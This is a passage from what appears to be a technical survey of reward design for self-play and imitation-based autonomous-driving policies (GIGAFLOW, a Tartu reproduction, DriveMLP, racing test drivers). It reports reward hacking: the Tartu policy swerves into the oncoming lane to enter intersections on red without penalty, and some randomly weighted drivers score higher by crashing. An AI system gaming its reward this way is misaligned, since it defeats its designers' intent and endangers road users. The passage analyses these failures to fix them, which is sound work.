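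In nuPlan, Jaeger and colleagues found that rewarding progress alone made the policy aggressive, with too little attention to collisions. They gave 60 of the 100 points for getting through the 15 seconds and 40 for progress. A car that stands still earns 60 points, and one that crashes halfway earns 49.6. Standing still correctly scores higher than crashing, but a policy that completes only about one trip in five and crashes halfway through the rest still scores as well on average as one that never moves.

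Raising the collision penalty does not solve the problem if other penalties grow with it. *Dreaming Across Towns* (2026) uses a summed reward for CARLA that subtracts 500 points for a collision and adds 200 for reaching the goal. At every step, it also subtracts the difference between the car's speed and a target of 5 metres per second. A stationary car loses at least 5 points per step, so after standing still for 100 steps it has lost at least as many points as it would in a collision.

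Knox and colleagues suggested starting from a competent policy or raising the penalty during training. *CORAL* raises the penalty for running red lights, introducing a large one in the second training stage and gradually increasing it. Shi and colleagues started from a model that could already drive, so they might have been able to use a larger collision penalty, but they kept CaRL's reward.

*Beyond Policy Support* trains on recorded drives instead of by trial and error, so the policy cannot respond to a collision penalty by ceasing to explore. The paper scores driving in stretches of 3.2 seconds. Any stretch that contains a collision scores −5, whatever progress the car has made, and rewards from later stretches no longer count. Standing still safely scores about zero, so it ranks above a crash.

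## Randomly weighted rewards in self-play: GIGAFLOW and its reproduction in Tartu

Roach and CaRL use reward weights that were fixed before training, so getting a gentler ride from either policy requires changing a weight and training again. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) instead drew random weights for each simulated driver and included them in the policy's input.

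This technique, called reward conditioning, lets one neural network drive in many styles. A car with a high comfort weight loses more points for hard braking than a car with a low one. The network receives the weight as an input, so it can learn to brake more gently when the weight is high. After training, a designer chooses a style by entering weights.

### Traffic made of one policy

GIGAFLOW, a system built by Cusumano-Towner and colleagues at Apple, trains by self-play, without recordings of human driving. It simulates 38,400 worlds at once, each with up to 150 road users, and a single policy controls every road user. The system randomly sets each road user's reward weights, its size, from the footprint of a pedestrian to a vehicle 7 metres long, and its response to the accelerator and the steering.

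A driver sees the positions and speeds of nearby road users but not their goals or reward weights. A car approaching from a side road may have a high penalty for collisions or almost none, so a driver that relies on others to brake will sometimes crash. GIGAFLOW also makes up to 5% of drivers occasionally fail to see other vehicles and up to 10% brake sharply at arbitrary moments.

Training with PPO covered 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on eight graphics processors. Most of this driving was uneventful, so the actions at most steps had an advantage close to zero. The system discarded these steps, about 80% of the total, which more than doubled the training speed.

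### Ten terms and their ranges

At the start of each episode, GIGAFLOW draws most of the weights uniformly from a range. In the table, w is the weight, v the speed and θ the angle between the car and its lane. d is the distance in metres from the car to the driver's preferred position in the lane, and Δt is the time step of 0.3 seconds.

| Term | Reward per step | Range of w |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | 1 for reaching a waypoint, or the final goal at under 3 m/s | fixed; goal radius 2 to 12 m |
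| Collision | −(w + 0.1v) | 0 to 3 |
| Leaving the road | −w | 0 to 3 |
| Red light | −w for crossing the stop line | 0 to 1 |
| Comfort | −w for each limit exceeded | 0 to 0.1 |
| Lane direction | wΔt · [min(cos θ, 0) + u · min(v cos θ, 0) + 0.0025(1 − 2θ/π)] | 0.00025 to 0.025; u from 0 to 1 |
| Lane position | −wΔt · [d − 0.05 exp(0.5 − d)], without the first d if θ is 60° or more | 0.00025 to 0.0075; preferred position up to 0.5 m off centre |
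| Speed | wΔt · max(cos θ, 0) if v is above 2.5 m/s | fixed at 0.0025 |
| Reversing | −wΔt | 0.00025 to 0.0075 |
| Time | −wΔt unless the car is at rest | fixed at 0.000025 |

The comfort term penalises driving that exceeds any of three limits: 3 metres per second squared for longitudinal acceleration, the same for lateral acceleration, and 5 metres per second cubed for jerk in either direction. The penalty for exceeding a limit is the same regardless of the size of the excess. At the highest weight, exceeding one limit for ten steps, or three seconds, cancels the reward for a waypoint.

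The policy controls the car by choosing a jerk value. Its ordinary choices are −4, 0 and 4, and only the emergency choice of −15 exceeds the limit. This set of actions already prevents most jolts, so the comfort term mainly discourages hard braking and fast cornering.

Random weights also create drivers that score higher by crashing. Suppose a car at 15 metres per second is 30 metres from an obstacle. Braking at 5 metres per second squared stops it in time, but it exceeds the acceleration limit for ten steps and the jerk limit for one, which loses 1.1 points at the highest comfort weight. Braking at 3 metres per second squared brings no penalty until the car hits the obstacle at 6.7 metres per second, which loses w + 0.67 points, where w is the driver's collision weight. If w is below about 0.4, crashing loses fewer points, ignoring any reward the driver could still get afterwards.

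Such drivers are useful hazards in training. For long tests of safe driving, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues set the collision weight to 3 and the comfort weight to 0.05. The penalty is then 0.55 points for the hard stop and 3.67 for the crash.

GIGAFLOW's reward also avoids Roach's problem with parked cars. A car standing straight in its preferred position earns less than 0.001 points per second, so it would need over 20 minutes to earn as much as it gets for reaching one waypoint. The time penalty doesn't apply while the car is stopped, so the car doesn't directly lose points by waiting at a red light.

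Waiting still reduces the return indirectly, because future rewards are discounted, here with a factor of 0.999. If a driver has goals worth 4 points ahead, waiting 10 seconds lowers their discounted value by about 0.13 points, and waiting 90 seconds lowers it by about 1.04, slightly more than the highest penalty for running the light. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues therefore capped red lights in training at 10 seconds. The trained policy also waited at the much longer red lights that occasionally occur in the benchmarks.

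### Three benchmarks and 3 million kilometres

Without further training, the policy beat the best specialised systems on three benchmarks. In nuPlan with reacting traffic, it scored 93.8 overall and 96.4 for comfort, compared with 92.2 and 93.4 for the best earlier system. On CARLA's original longest6 routes, its driving score was 92, compared with 83 for the best hand-designed driver. In Waymax, a simulator based on recorded traffic, it collided in 0.43% of 44,097 scenes.

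Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also ran a long test in which copies of the policy drove all the cars with the safe weights. The cars averaged 3 million km between collisions or departures from the road. US drivers average about 829,000 km per police-reported crash, but the policy had the advantage of sharing the road only with equally careful copies of itself.

GIGAFLOW's reward alone would do poorly on Knox and colleagues' check of how much risk a reward allows. With the safe weights, a collision at 10 metres per second subtracts 4 points, and completing the longest trip, with three waypoints and a final goal, adds 4. If crashes end trips halfway, a car that crashes once per trip length driven scores the same as a parked car. The trained policy crashes far less often than that, because it can nearly always arrive without a collision.

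GIGAFLOW's driving only partly resembles human driving. In a test of how well simulated road users reproduce recorded ones, it scored 0.62, compared with 0.66 for the best imitation-trained system and 0.50 for cars that never move. It did worst on speed, scoring 0.26, while the imitation-trained systems scored 0.33 to 0.48. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that policies trained like GIGAFLOW may behave unpredictably around people.

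### A similar system for Tartu

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, built a similar system at the University of Tartu in Estonia, aiming to drive a real car in the city. They used the open-source simulator PufferDrive and a detailed map with 436 km of lanes. Each episode places 32 vehicles in an area of 200 by 200 metres. Each driver gets up to eight waypoints, about five seconds apart at the speed limit.

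The reward follows GIGAFLOW's, with steps of 0.1 seconds. The symbols in the table have the same meaning as before.

| Term | Reward per step | Range of w |
|---|---|---|
| Waypoint | 0.25 for reaching it | fixed; radius 1 to 3 m |
| Collision with a vehicle | −w(1 + 0.1v) | 0 to 1 |
| Collision with the road edge | −w(1 + 0.1v) | 0 to 1 |
| Red light | −w for crossing the stop line | 0 to 1 |
| Comfort | −w if longitudinal or lateral acceleration exceeds 3 m/s² | 0 to 0.01 |
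| Lane position | w · [0.05 exp(0.5 − d) − d] if θ is below 60° | 0.000025 to 0.0025; preferred position up to 0.3 m off centre |
| Lane direction | w · [min(cos θ, 0) + 0.0025(1 − 2θ/π)] | 0.000025 to 0.025 |
| Speed | 0.00025 · max(cos θ, 0) from 2.5 m/s | fixed |

At the highest comfort weight, a car loses 0.01 points for each step above the acceleration limit, so 25 such steps, or 2.5 seconds, cancel the 0.25 points for one waypoint. This is close to GIGAFLOW's three seconds, although GIGAFLOW's waypoints can be much farther apart.

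The weight also determines how much time a harsh manoeuvre must save to increase the car's total reward. A Tartu car on schedule earns 0.05 points per second from waypoints. If each lost second reduces its reward by that amount, one second of harsh driving at the highest weight increases the total only if it saves more than two seconds. At a tenth of that weight, it has to save more than 0.2 seconds.

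The Tartu reward has no jerk term, and the policy chooses accelerations directly, from 0, ±1.33, ±2.67 and ±4 metres per second squared. A car can switch from 2.67 to −2.67 in a single step, a jerk of 53 metres per second cubed, without a penalty. GIGAFLOW's list of actions rules this out. The Tartu tests cover collisions, traffic rules and progress but not ride comfort, so they don't show how often the policy made such abrupt switches.

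In early experiments, cars took sharp bends faster than any real car could. Sisask and colleagues then added a limit on tyre friction to the simulator, so a car that enters a bend too fast now runs wide.

### The gap to GIGAFLOW

Sisask and colleagues trained two networks with about 600,000 parameters each, a tenth the size of GIGAFLOW's. One is a Transformer, which relates all observed objects to one another. The other, called Deep Sets, first summarises each type of object. For the tests, they set all reward weights to their maximum and the preferred lane position to the centre.

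| Test | Transformer | Deep Sets | GIGAFLOW |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA test routes, driving score | 29 | 30 | 93 |
| CARLA LAV routes, driving score | 17 | 27 | 99 |
| CARLA longest6 routes, driving score | 23 | 18 | 92 |
| Waymax, scenes with a collision | 2.20% | 4.32% | 0.43% |
| Waymax, combined score | 96.4 | 93.6 | 99.2 |

The reward accounts for only part of this gap. Each Tartu network trained for 8 to 10 days on a single graphics processor, which gave the Transformer 57 years of driving and Deep Sets 630, compared with GIGAFLOW's 9,500. GIGAFLOW also trained on altered versions of CARLA's maps, which were new to the Tartu policies. The Tartu policies turned the wrong way in 45% of the CARLA scenarios and got stuck in 17%, sometimes in the middle of a tight turn.

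The low driving scores also don't show how the two networks differed. On the CARLA test routes, the Transformer completed 84% of the distance and Deep Sets 56%, but the Transformer ran red lights almost twice as often, and the penalties for this cancelled the advantage it gained by driving further.

### Red lights and the oncoming lane

Sisask and colleagues inspected 110 of the Transformer's red-light violations by hand. In about 84% of them, the car had crossed the stop line before the light turned red but was not yet fully inside the intersection. CARLA counts this as a violation, but the training reward penalises a car only if it touches the stop line while the light is red, so the policy had no reason to learn CARLA's rule.

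The other 16%, or about 18, were reward hacking. The training simulator represents a traffic light as a coloured line across the lane that enters the intersection, but not across the oncoming lane. The policy learned to swerve into the oncoming lane, go around the line and enter the intersection on red without a penalty.

A rough calculation shows why this can increase the total reward. With the weights from the tests, the penalty is 1 point for crossing a red line and up to 0.25 points per second for driving against the lane direction. Suppose the light will stay red for another 8 seconds, and a moving car would earn 0.05 points per second from waypoints. The car then loses 0.4 points by waiting, 1 point by crossing the line, and up to 0.25 points by detouring through the oncoming lane for one second. This leaves out discounting and the risk of meeting another car.

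The problem is where the simulator registers a violation. Raising the red-light weight would not help, because it would increase the penalty for crossing the line but not for taking the detour. Sisask and colleagues propose an additional penalty for driving through an intersection while the light is red, whichever lane the car came from.

The GIGAFLOW policy ran very few red lights in the same benchmarks. This surprised Sisask and colleagues because, to their knowledge, GIGAFLOW's traffic lights and red-light penalty work much like their own. GIGAFLOW's larger network, longer training or different maps might explain the difference.

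*An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* describes a similar loophole. Its first reward penalised the car if it failed to brake within a set distance of a red light or a pedestrian crossing. With a long distance the car stopped too early, and with a short one it learned to bypass the penalty and break the rule. The paper replaced the distance rule with an invisible stationary car at the stop line, so that stopping at a light became ordinary car following. This works in its simulation because the car cannot steer. In Tartu, the car could steer around an invisible car in one lane, just as it can steer around the stop line.

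### Yielding without priority

Tartu's map stores stop signs and yield signs as the same kind of line. Yield signs are much more common in the city, so Sisask and colleagues treated every such line as a yield line and set no penalty for crossing it. They then watched 117 stop-sign violations in CARLA:

- In 62% of them, no other vehicle was present or the car did not need to interact with it.
- In 24%, the car did stop for another vehicle, but before or after the sign.
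- In 14%, or about 16 cases, the car failed to stop and created a dangerous situation.

Most of these violations are relatively minor, but a further test on the Tartu map revealed a more serious problem with right of way. In 63 scenes, a car on a main road and a car behind a stop line on a side road were on course to collide. All 63 ended without a collision, but in 59% of them the car on the main road gave way to the car on the side road. When Sisask and colleagues hid the stop lines from the policy, the outcome changed in only one scene.

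The reward explains this result. When two cars meet, the penalty for colliding doesn't depend on which goes first. Copies of one policy can therefore learn any convention that avoids a crash, including one that ignores the signs. A human driver on the main road, however, would expect the other car to wait.

The results with pedestrians were similar. When a pedestrian waited at a crosswalk, the car stopped in 39% of 64 scenes. When the pedestrian walked across, the car stopped before the crosswalk in 14% of cases, drove across behind the pedestrian in 71%, and cut in front in 15%. Sisask and colleagues count the first two outcomes as yielding, for a yielding rate of 85%, but passing closely behind someone on a crosswalk is not what most traffic codes require.

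The car did learn one rule, turning from the correct lane, without a dedicated reward term. In 128 scenes where it had to turn but started in the wrong lane, it turned from the wrong lane only once. For left turns, however, it usually changed lanes only one to three seconds before turning.

### Testing whether the weights matter

A policy can receive reward weights as input without using them, so both teams tested whether the weights changed the driving. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues drew 200 random sets of weights, ran the policy on the same nuPlan scenes with each set, and grouped the resulting paths. They then calculated which weight was most informative about a path's group, fixed that weight and repeated the calculation.

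The preferred lane position came first, followed by the goal radius, the weight on lane position and the weight on comfort. With a comfort weight near zero, the car took bends more aggressively, which kept it in its lane and earned more points for its lane position. The effect of one weight therefore depends on the others, and raising the comfort weight may also make the car stray farther from the lane centre in bends.

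Sisask and colleagues counted events in the last tenth of the Transformer's training and plotted them against the weights of the cars involved. Cars with a very low weight on hitting the road edge hit it more often. The frequency was flat for weights above 0.25, which make up three-quarters of the range.

Pairs of cars in which both collision weights were below 0.1 made up 1% of all pairs but 8% of collisions. Pairs with at least one such car made up about 19% of all pairs but 49% of collisions. The other driver's weight made little difference, perhaps because a careful driver can do only so much to avoid a reckless one. The cars also kept close to their preferred lane positions, except when the preferred position was near 0.3 metres, where the road edge probably left too little room.

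These plots confirm that the policy responds to three of its inputs. They do not include the comfort weight.

### Comfort weights set by passengers

*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Personalized Autonomous Driving* (Surmann, de Heuvel and Bennewitz, 2025) tested a comfort weight directly. Its policy drives in CARLA from camera images that the simulator has already divided into road, vehicles and other classes. A passenger sets weights for comfort, speed, efficiency and aggressiveness that add up to 1. A separate core reward for progress and avoiding collisions stays fixed.

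At each step, the comfort reward is

r = 1.2 − 0.1|Δθ| − 0.05|Δu| − 0.3|Δv| − 0.3|Δa| − 0.03|j|,

where Δ marks the change since the last step, θ is the steering, u the accelerator or brake setting, v the speed, a the longitudinal acceleration and j the jerk. The policy acts ten times per second, so a purely longitudinal jerk equals 10Δa. The last two terms then penalise the same change twice, which Knox and colleagues' sixth check would catch.

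Raising the comfort weight from 0 to 1 significantly reduced average jerk, as intended. It also reduced average speed, so a passenger who only wants softer braking gets a slower trip as well. In a right turn at a T-junction, the car averaged about 2 metres per second with all the weight on comfort and 4.1 with all the weight on speed. The comfort reward itself favours slow driving, because a parked car earns the full 1.2 points for comfort at every step and a slow car earns almost as much. But raising the comfort weight also lowers the other weights, including the one on speed, so the experiment can't separate the two causes.

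The policy did not yet drive well with any setting. Averaged over all preferences, it completed 57% of its routes and had a driving score of 42, even though it did not have to obey traffic lights.

The passenger-directed framework trains separate policies for its fast and comfort modes and switches between them, instead of feeding weights to one policy. A language model translates the passenger's request into fast, comfort or stop and asks for confirmation. It interpreted 32 of 33 test requests correctly but mistook a request to stop for a request for comfort. With such an interface, a misunderstanding can switch the car to the wrong reward when an error matters most to the passenger.

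### From exact positions to camera images

GIGAFLOW and the Tartu policies receive exact positions and speeds, which a real car has to estimate from its sensors. Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026) extended reward conditioning to camera images in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*. They first trained a small teacher policy with PPO on exact data, using a reward modelled on GIGAFLOW's. A larger student policy then learned to plan the same paths from simple rendered images. The student received the same reward weights as the teacher, so it learned the whole range of driving styles. Finally, they adapted the student's image processing to real camera images.

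For the tests, they fixed the weights at what they call a careful-driver setting. In HUGSIM, a photorealistic simulator, the student scored 38.5, compared with 35.7 for the same planner trained to imitate human drivers. Its collisions were also slower, averaging 1.95 metres per second instead of 5.27.

The self-play version did worse than the imitation version on one of the two comfort scores in NAVSIM-v2, a benchmark built on real recordings. On this score, extended comfort, it got 49.8 from recorded positions, compared with 73.3 for the imitation version. From artificially shifted positions, the scores were 58.8 and 76.2. The two versions were almost equal on the other score, history comfort. A simpler version of the planner showed the same pattern.

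The careful-driver setting already used the highest comfort weight in the training range, 0.05, which is half of GIGAFLOW's maximum. A designer who wants a smoother ride would have to set a weight above that range, and the policy might not respond sensibly because it was never trained on such a weight. The alternative is to widen the range and retrain, which reward conditioning was supposed to avoid.

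### Choosing ranges instead of weights

Random weights remove one part of the design problem, because a policy conditioned on the weights needs only one long training run, and new weights can then be tried in a test drive. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues suggest adjusting the weights after training until the car drives as much like an ideal recorded driver as possible. Random weights also make the traffic harder to predict than a single well-chosen set would.

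But the designer still has to choose the ranges, and the choice affects what the policy learns. A range that is too narrow, as the comfort range of Rowe and colleagues may be, excludes the driving style the designer wants. If much of a range has no effect, as with Tartu's road-edge penalty, many simulated drivers behave alike.

The distribution within a range matters too. Tartu's weights for lane position run from 0.000025 to 0.0025, a factor of 100. A uniform draw would give only 9% of drivers a weight below 0.00025, so Sisask and colleagues drew half of the weights from below that value and half from above it.

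Designers also have to pick the weights for actual driving. GIGAFLOW's safe setting puts the comfort weight in the middle of its range, while the Tartu tests set every weight, including comfort, to its maximum. The careful-driver setting of Rowe and colleagues sets the penalty for speeding to zero. GIGAFLOW's policy takes twelve such numbers, and even three possible values for each give 531,441 combinations. The figure of 3 million km between incidents applies to only one of these. Letting passengers choose freely would require evidence for many more, which is a good reason to prevent them from changing the safety terms, as Surmann and colleagues do.

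Changing the weights cannot fix a badly defined term or supply a missing one. A comfort term that starts at 3 metres per second squared gives no penalty at 2.9, whatever its weight. A higher red-light penalty does not keep cars out of the oncoming lane, and without a term for priority, the reward gives a car on a side road no incentive to yield. Sisask and colleagues have not found a general rule for deciding whether a car has yielded at a stop line, so they cannot write such a term yet. They suggest adding human driving data to self-play instead, as *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) does.

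## Rewarding closeness to a recorded trajectory

Self-play taught the Tartu cars to avoid each other but not to give way at a yield line. Recordings of human driving include habits like yielding, so no one has to define them. The most direct way to use a recording is to reward the car for staying close to the recorded trajectory.

### From a safety reward to a distance penalty

Researchers at Waymo, the robotaxi company, at first kept the recordings outside the reward. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, trained a policy on over 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, cut into ten-second segments. Training maximised

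return + λ · average log-probability of the recorded driver's actions.

The reward covers only safety. It is zero while the car keeps at least a metre from other vehicles and from the road edge, and it falls as the car comes closer.

On the most difficult 1% of test scenes, the policy trained on both imitation and the reward crashed or left the road in 2.6% of cases, compared with 4.2% for the better of two imitation-only methods and 4.3% for a policy trained on the reward alone. On the full test set, the combination had no advantage over that imitation method (2.8% against 2.5%). It also covered only 88% of the recorded drivers' distance, compared with 97% for imitation and 71% for the reward alone. The reward is never positive, so a car standing in free space receives no penalty, and only the imitation term encourages driving. Adding a small bonus for progress recovered much of the distance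 with little loss of safety.

Peng, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Agent Behaviors with RL Fine-tuning for Autonomous Driving*, moved the recordings into the reward. Their model drives all the vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians in a scene, to provide realistic traffic for testing other software. It first learned to imitate recordings, and reinforcement learning then refined it with the reward

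r = −(distance in metres from the recorded position) − λ · (1 during a collision, otherwise 0).

With the collision penalty weighted at λ = 2, the smaller of two models ended up 2.4 metres from the recorded positions on average, instead of 6.3. Its score for realistic collision behaviour rose from 0.54 to 0.86, on a scale where the recordings themselves score 1. With λ = 0 it still reached 0.83, so the distance term alone brought most of the gain. Recorded drivers hardly ever collide, so road users who stay close to their recorded positions rarely do either. Raising λ to 10 lowered the score to 0.83 and increased the average distance to 3.1 metres. Turning speeds became slightly less realistic after the refinement, perhaps because the reward compares only positions, not how a car moves between them.

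### The formula in DriveMLP

*DriveMLP*, from Mercedes-Benz and several German universities, uses the distance to the log to train a policy for a single car, without imitating first. All other road users repeat their logged paths. The reward is

r = 0.7 · exp( −δ / 3κ ) + 0.3 · exp( −|v − v*| / 4 ),

where δ is the distance between the car and the recorded driver, κ is the distance the recorded driver covered in the last step, and v and v* are the two speeds in metres per second. A perfect match earns 1 point per step.

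Dividing by κ makes the formula more tolerant at high speed. At a steady speed, δ/κ is the delay in steps, so a car one second behind the log loses the same number of points in town as on a motorway. But when the recorded driver stands still, κ is zero apart from a small constant that prevents division by zero, so a car that has stopped half a metre from the recorded position earns almost nothing for its position until that driver moves off.

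During training, a drive ends with a 1-point penalty if the car leaves the drivable area, touches another road user or obstacle, or deviates too far from the recorded speed. The speed rule applies when the recorded driver is going faster than 1 metre per second, and it requires |v/v* − 1| > 1, where v is the car's speed and v* is the recorded speed. This means the car must be going more than twice the recorded speed. A stationary car gives a value of exactly 1, so the rule never ends a drive because the car is too slow.

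*DriveMLP* also gives a statistical interpretation. If deviations from the log were Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the log-probability of a deviation δ would be −δ²/(2σ²) plus a constant. Minimizing the deviations would then maximize the likelihood of the recorded drive under the policy.

The correspondence is loose because the formula uses neither a logarithm nor a square, and the difference matters when there are two good ways to drive. Suppose half of the recorded drivers pass a stationary van on the left and half on the right, and the policy cannot tell which side the recorded driver took. If steering for the middle, straight at the van, earns a position score of 0.6, then choosing the recorded side earns 1 and choosing the other side, which is twice as far from the recorded path as the middle is, earns 0.36. Picking a side therefore earns 0.68 on average, more than the middle.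 A squared penalty would favour the middle, because it would subtract 1 unit there and either 0 or 4 for picking a side, which is 2 on average. A penalty equal to the raw distance would give the two choices the same average score.

### Two seconds at a crosswalk

A recorded driver stops for a pedestrian and moves off as soon as the pedestrian has left the car's lane. The policy waits two seconds longer, until the pedestrian reaches the pavement. It then drives exactly as the recorded driver did, accelerating at 2 metres per second squared to 10 metres per second (36 km/h). Most passengers would call this good driving.

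The table compares the car with the log, taking steps of one second, the interval at which the policy of *DriveMLP* acts in training.

| Time since the recorded driver moved off | Distance behind | Speed difference | Reward under the formula (at most 1) | Reward under a raw distance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 4 m | 4 m/s | 0.56 | −4 |
| 5 s | 16 m | 4 m/s | 0.50 | −16 |
| 7 s | 20 m | 0 | 0.66 | −20 |
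| 15 s | 20 m | 0 | 0.66 | −20 |

After seven seconds the car is driving at the recorded speed in the recorded lane, but it stays 20 metres behind the recorded position and loses a third of a point at every further step.

A raw distance penalty would encourage a car that is behind the recorded trajectory to speed until it caught up. The formula in *DriveMLP* discourages this because driving 1 metre per second faster for one second loses 0.07 points through the speed term. The metre it gains is worth only 0.04 points over the rest of the drive, given the discount factor of 0.7.

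The formula still favours moving off early. A policy that always matches the log has a discounted return of about 3.3 points, and the wait lowers it by 1.4. A collision in the first second would leave a return of −1, so waiting scores better only if moving off with the recorded driver has a collision risk above about 31%. In training that risk is zero, because the pedestrian repeats a walk during which the recorded driver moved off safely. Extra caution therefore never raises the return in training, although a pedestrian on a real street might turn back.

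### Other road users respond to the recorded driver

The wait can have a worse consequence if a car stood behind the recorded driver. In replay, that car moves off when it did in the log, after the road ahead had cleared, even though the policy's car is still standing there. If the gap was 3 metres and both drivers accelerated in the same way, the car behind hits the waiting car in under two seconds. The drive ends with the collision penalty, which trains the policy to associate waiting with crashes.

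Peng and colleagues describe the same artefact when a cautious planner brakes earlier than the recorded driver. Lu and colleagues list 40 failures each for their combined policy and the imitation method. In 15 of the combined policy's failures and 6 of the imitation method's, a replayed road user ran into the car because the car had departed from the log. The combined policy was safer but departed from the logs more often, so replay probably understates its advantage.

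Simulated traffic that reacts to the car would remove these collisions, but it would also undermine the reward. Suppose the recorded driver turned left through a gap in oncoming traffic. If the simulated car is two seconds behind, the gap may have closed and the car may have to wait while the recorded position moves away down the side street. The distance between them then measures a difference in circumstances rather than in driving skill. For this reason, *DriveMLP* treats its reward as undefined in reactive traffic and uses only replay for training.

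Peng and colleagues' model does let road users react to one another in training. This may work because the reward encourages each road user to stay close to its own recorded trajectory, which keeps the whole scene close to what happened, and because each scene lasts only eight seconds.

### What the distance reward achieved

On the nuPlan benchmark, *DriveMLP* compares several ways of training the same network.

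| Training method | Replayed traffic | Reacting traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating recorded actions | 53.6 | 32.4 |
| A reward learned by a second network that tells policy and human apart | 51.7 | 58.7 |
| Imitation combined with a safety reward, as in 2022 | 77.2 | 78.1 |
| Raw distance, as in 2024 | 50.5 | 47.6 |
| Full formula | 90.4 | 86.5 |

The form of the penalty matters as much as using one at all. Penalizing raw distance from the recording did about as badly as plain imitation in replayed traffic, though it had worked for Waymo's traffic model, which could already drive when reinforcement learning began. Removing only the speed term lowered the scores to 87.4 and 84.9. The rule that ends a drive at a collision mattered more, and the scores were 80.1 and 79.1 without it.

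The best earlier imitation planner, with six times as many parameters, scored 90.4 and 83.3. *DriveMLP* omits planners trained on rule-based rewards from its comparison, including CaRL, which scored higher in reacting traffic, at 90.6.

Replaying the recorded human drive in reactive traffic scores 82.0, less than the policy that learned from such drives. The simulated cars brake and accelerate differently from the original ones, and a fixed recording cannot adapt to them. The policy learned to respond to the traffic around it, even though training penalised it for every departure from the recording.

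*DriveMLP* had a somewhat rougher ride than the imitation planner Diffusion Planner, meeting the benchmark's comfort limits in 87.4% of replayed scenes compared with 92.5%. Its reward has no term for acceleration or jerk. The policy also holds each action for one second in training but chooses a new one ten times per second in the test, which allows abrupt changes it never experienced in training. Other failures include late braking, turns that end in the opposite lane, and missed gaps at intersections.

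### Matching the path and leaving the timing free

A designer can avoid the penalty at the crosswalk by comparing the car's position with the nearest point on the recorded path, regardless of when the driver reached that point. The late car then loses no reward, because it follows the same path. But a car that crossed without stopping for the pedestrian would lose no reward either, so a path penalty needs to be combined with terms for speed and safety. The car also still loses reward when it steers around an obstacle that was absent from the recording.

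Racing suits this approach, because a car alone on a track has no traffic to respond to and a reward for progress takes care of speed. Race teams want simulated drivers that resemble their own, so that they can test changes to a car without occupying a professional. Subosits, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Autonomous Test Driver*, trained such a driver at Toyota Research Institute for a simulated Lexus racing car. At each point of the track they subtracted

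(y − μ)² / σ²,

where y is the car's sideways position and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the professional driver's positions there. A lower limit on σ keeps the penalty from becoming extreme. Apart from a constant and a factor of two, this is the Gaussian log-probability, and it is strictest where the professional is most consistent.

The penalty reduced the deviation from the human path from about 86,000 to 508, in the units of the formula. Average lap time also fell, from 96.69 to 96.42 seconds, even though the penalty can only lower the reward. Subosits and colleagues conclude that the professional's line was slightly better than the one the policy had found on its own. The policy drove this line faster than the professional, whose best lap in the standard car took 98.38 seconds.

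Adding a loss for imitating the professional's actions, without the path penalty, made the policy choose nearly the same steering and pedal positions as the professional when shown the recorded situations. But when the policy drove by itself, its path was as far from the human one as before, because small errors carried it into situations that the recordings do not cover. A path penalty counteracts this drift because it applies wherever the policy goes.

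*Behavior-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Credit Assignment for High-Performance Control* (Ju, Tauberschmidt and colleagues at Porsche and TU Darmstadt, 2026) also leaves timing free, but replaces the fixed weight with a minimum level of resemblance. During training, the weight on resemblance rises when the policy falls below this level and drops when the policy exceeds it. The network is also trained to predict its own path a few seconds ahead. When policies with and without the resemblance reward were both trained to make this prediction, the reward cut the average distance from the reference path from 0.80 to 0.35 metres and the lap time from 66.45 to 66.32 seconds.

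On one lap, the policy followed nearly the same line as the professional but gained time at two points by staying on the accelerator where the professional lifted off before braking. A reward for matching the professional's timing would have penalised both improvements. Ju and colleagues then ran policies on three versions of a car that a professional had tested. The version with the best balance of speed and consistency was of the kind the professional preferred, though this comparison relies on one driver's impressions.

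### When recorded drivers break the rules

In public traffic, a reward for driving like the recorded driver also favours the offences that drivers commit. Many drivers roll slowly through a stop sign when nobody is coming. If the recorded driver does this and the policy makes a full stop that takes one second longer, the formula in *DriveMLP* subtracts about 0.2 points at every later step.

Regulators do not accept rolling stops from an automated car. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), filed with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, Tesla recalled 53,822 cars because its driver-assistance software could pass through all-way stops at up to 5.6 mph (9 km/h). The function worked only if the driver had enabled it, visibility was good, no relevant moving cars, cyclists or pedestrians were near, and all the roads at the intersection had speed limits of 30 mph or less.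 Tesla knew of no crashes related to the function. After two meetings with NHTSA, the company agreed to disable it through a software update.

Tesla deliberately designed the rolling stop and wrote its conditions into the software, so it did not result from a learned reward. Fox Business' *Tesla recalling 54,000 Full Self-Driving vehicles that may run stop signs* quotes the settings menu's description of assertive mode, in which the car "may perform rolling stops."

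Learning from people can produce the same behaviour without anyone choosing it. Tesla's *Article 39* describes the company's current system as a neural network that learns to imitate high-quality, safe human driving. The car news site InsideEVs reported that when Tesla demonstrated an early version of its learned system, the car slowed at a stop sign and drove on without halting. Ashok Elluswamy of Tesla said that only 0.5% of drivers in the company's data stop completely at stop signs, and Elon Musk said that Tesla had specially trained the system to obey the signs because regulators insisted. At that rate, a designer who kept only the lawful recordings would discard 199 of every 200 approaches to a stop sign. The alternative is to add a separate penalty for failing to stop, large enough to outweigh the points the car loses by falling behind the log.

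## Keeping a self-trained policy close to a human driving model

A model fitted to many recordings is more flexible than a reward for matching a single one, because it can evaluate actions even in situations that no recorded driver was in. Designers can therefore use it in self-play, where it may replace many of the hand-written terms that GIGAFLOW needs.

### Thirty minutes of driving as an anchor

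Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, built such a system in two steps. They first fitted a reference policy τ to 30 minutes of human driving by maximising the probability it gives to the recorded actions. The recordings are 200 nine-second scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a public collection of real traffic. Cornelisse and Vinitsky used only the path of the car carrying the sensors, because its recorded position is more accurate than that of surrounding cars.

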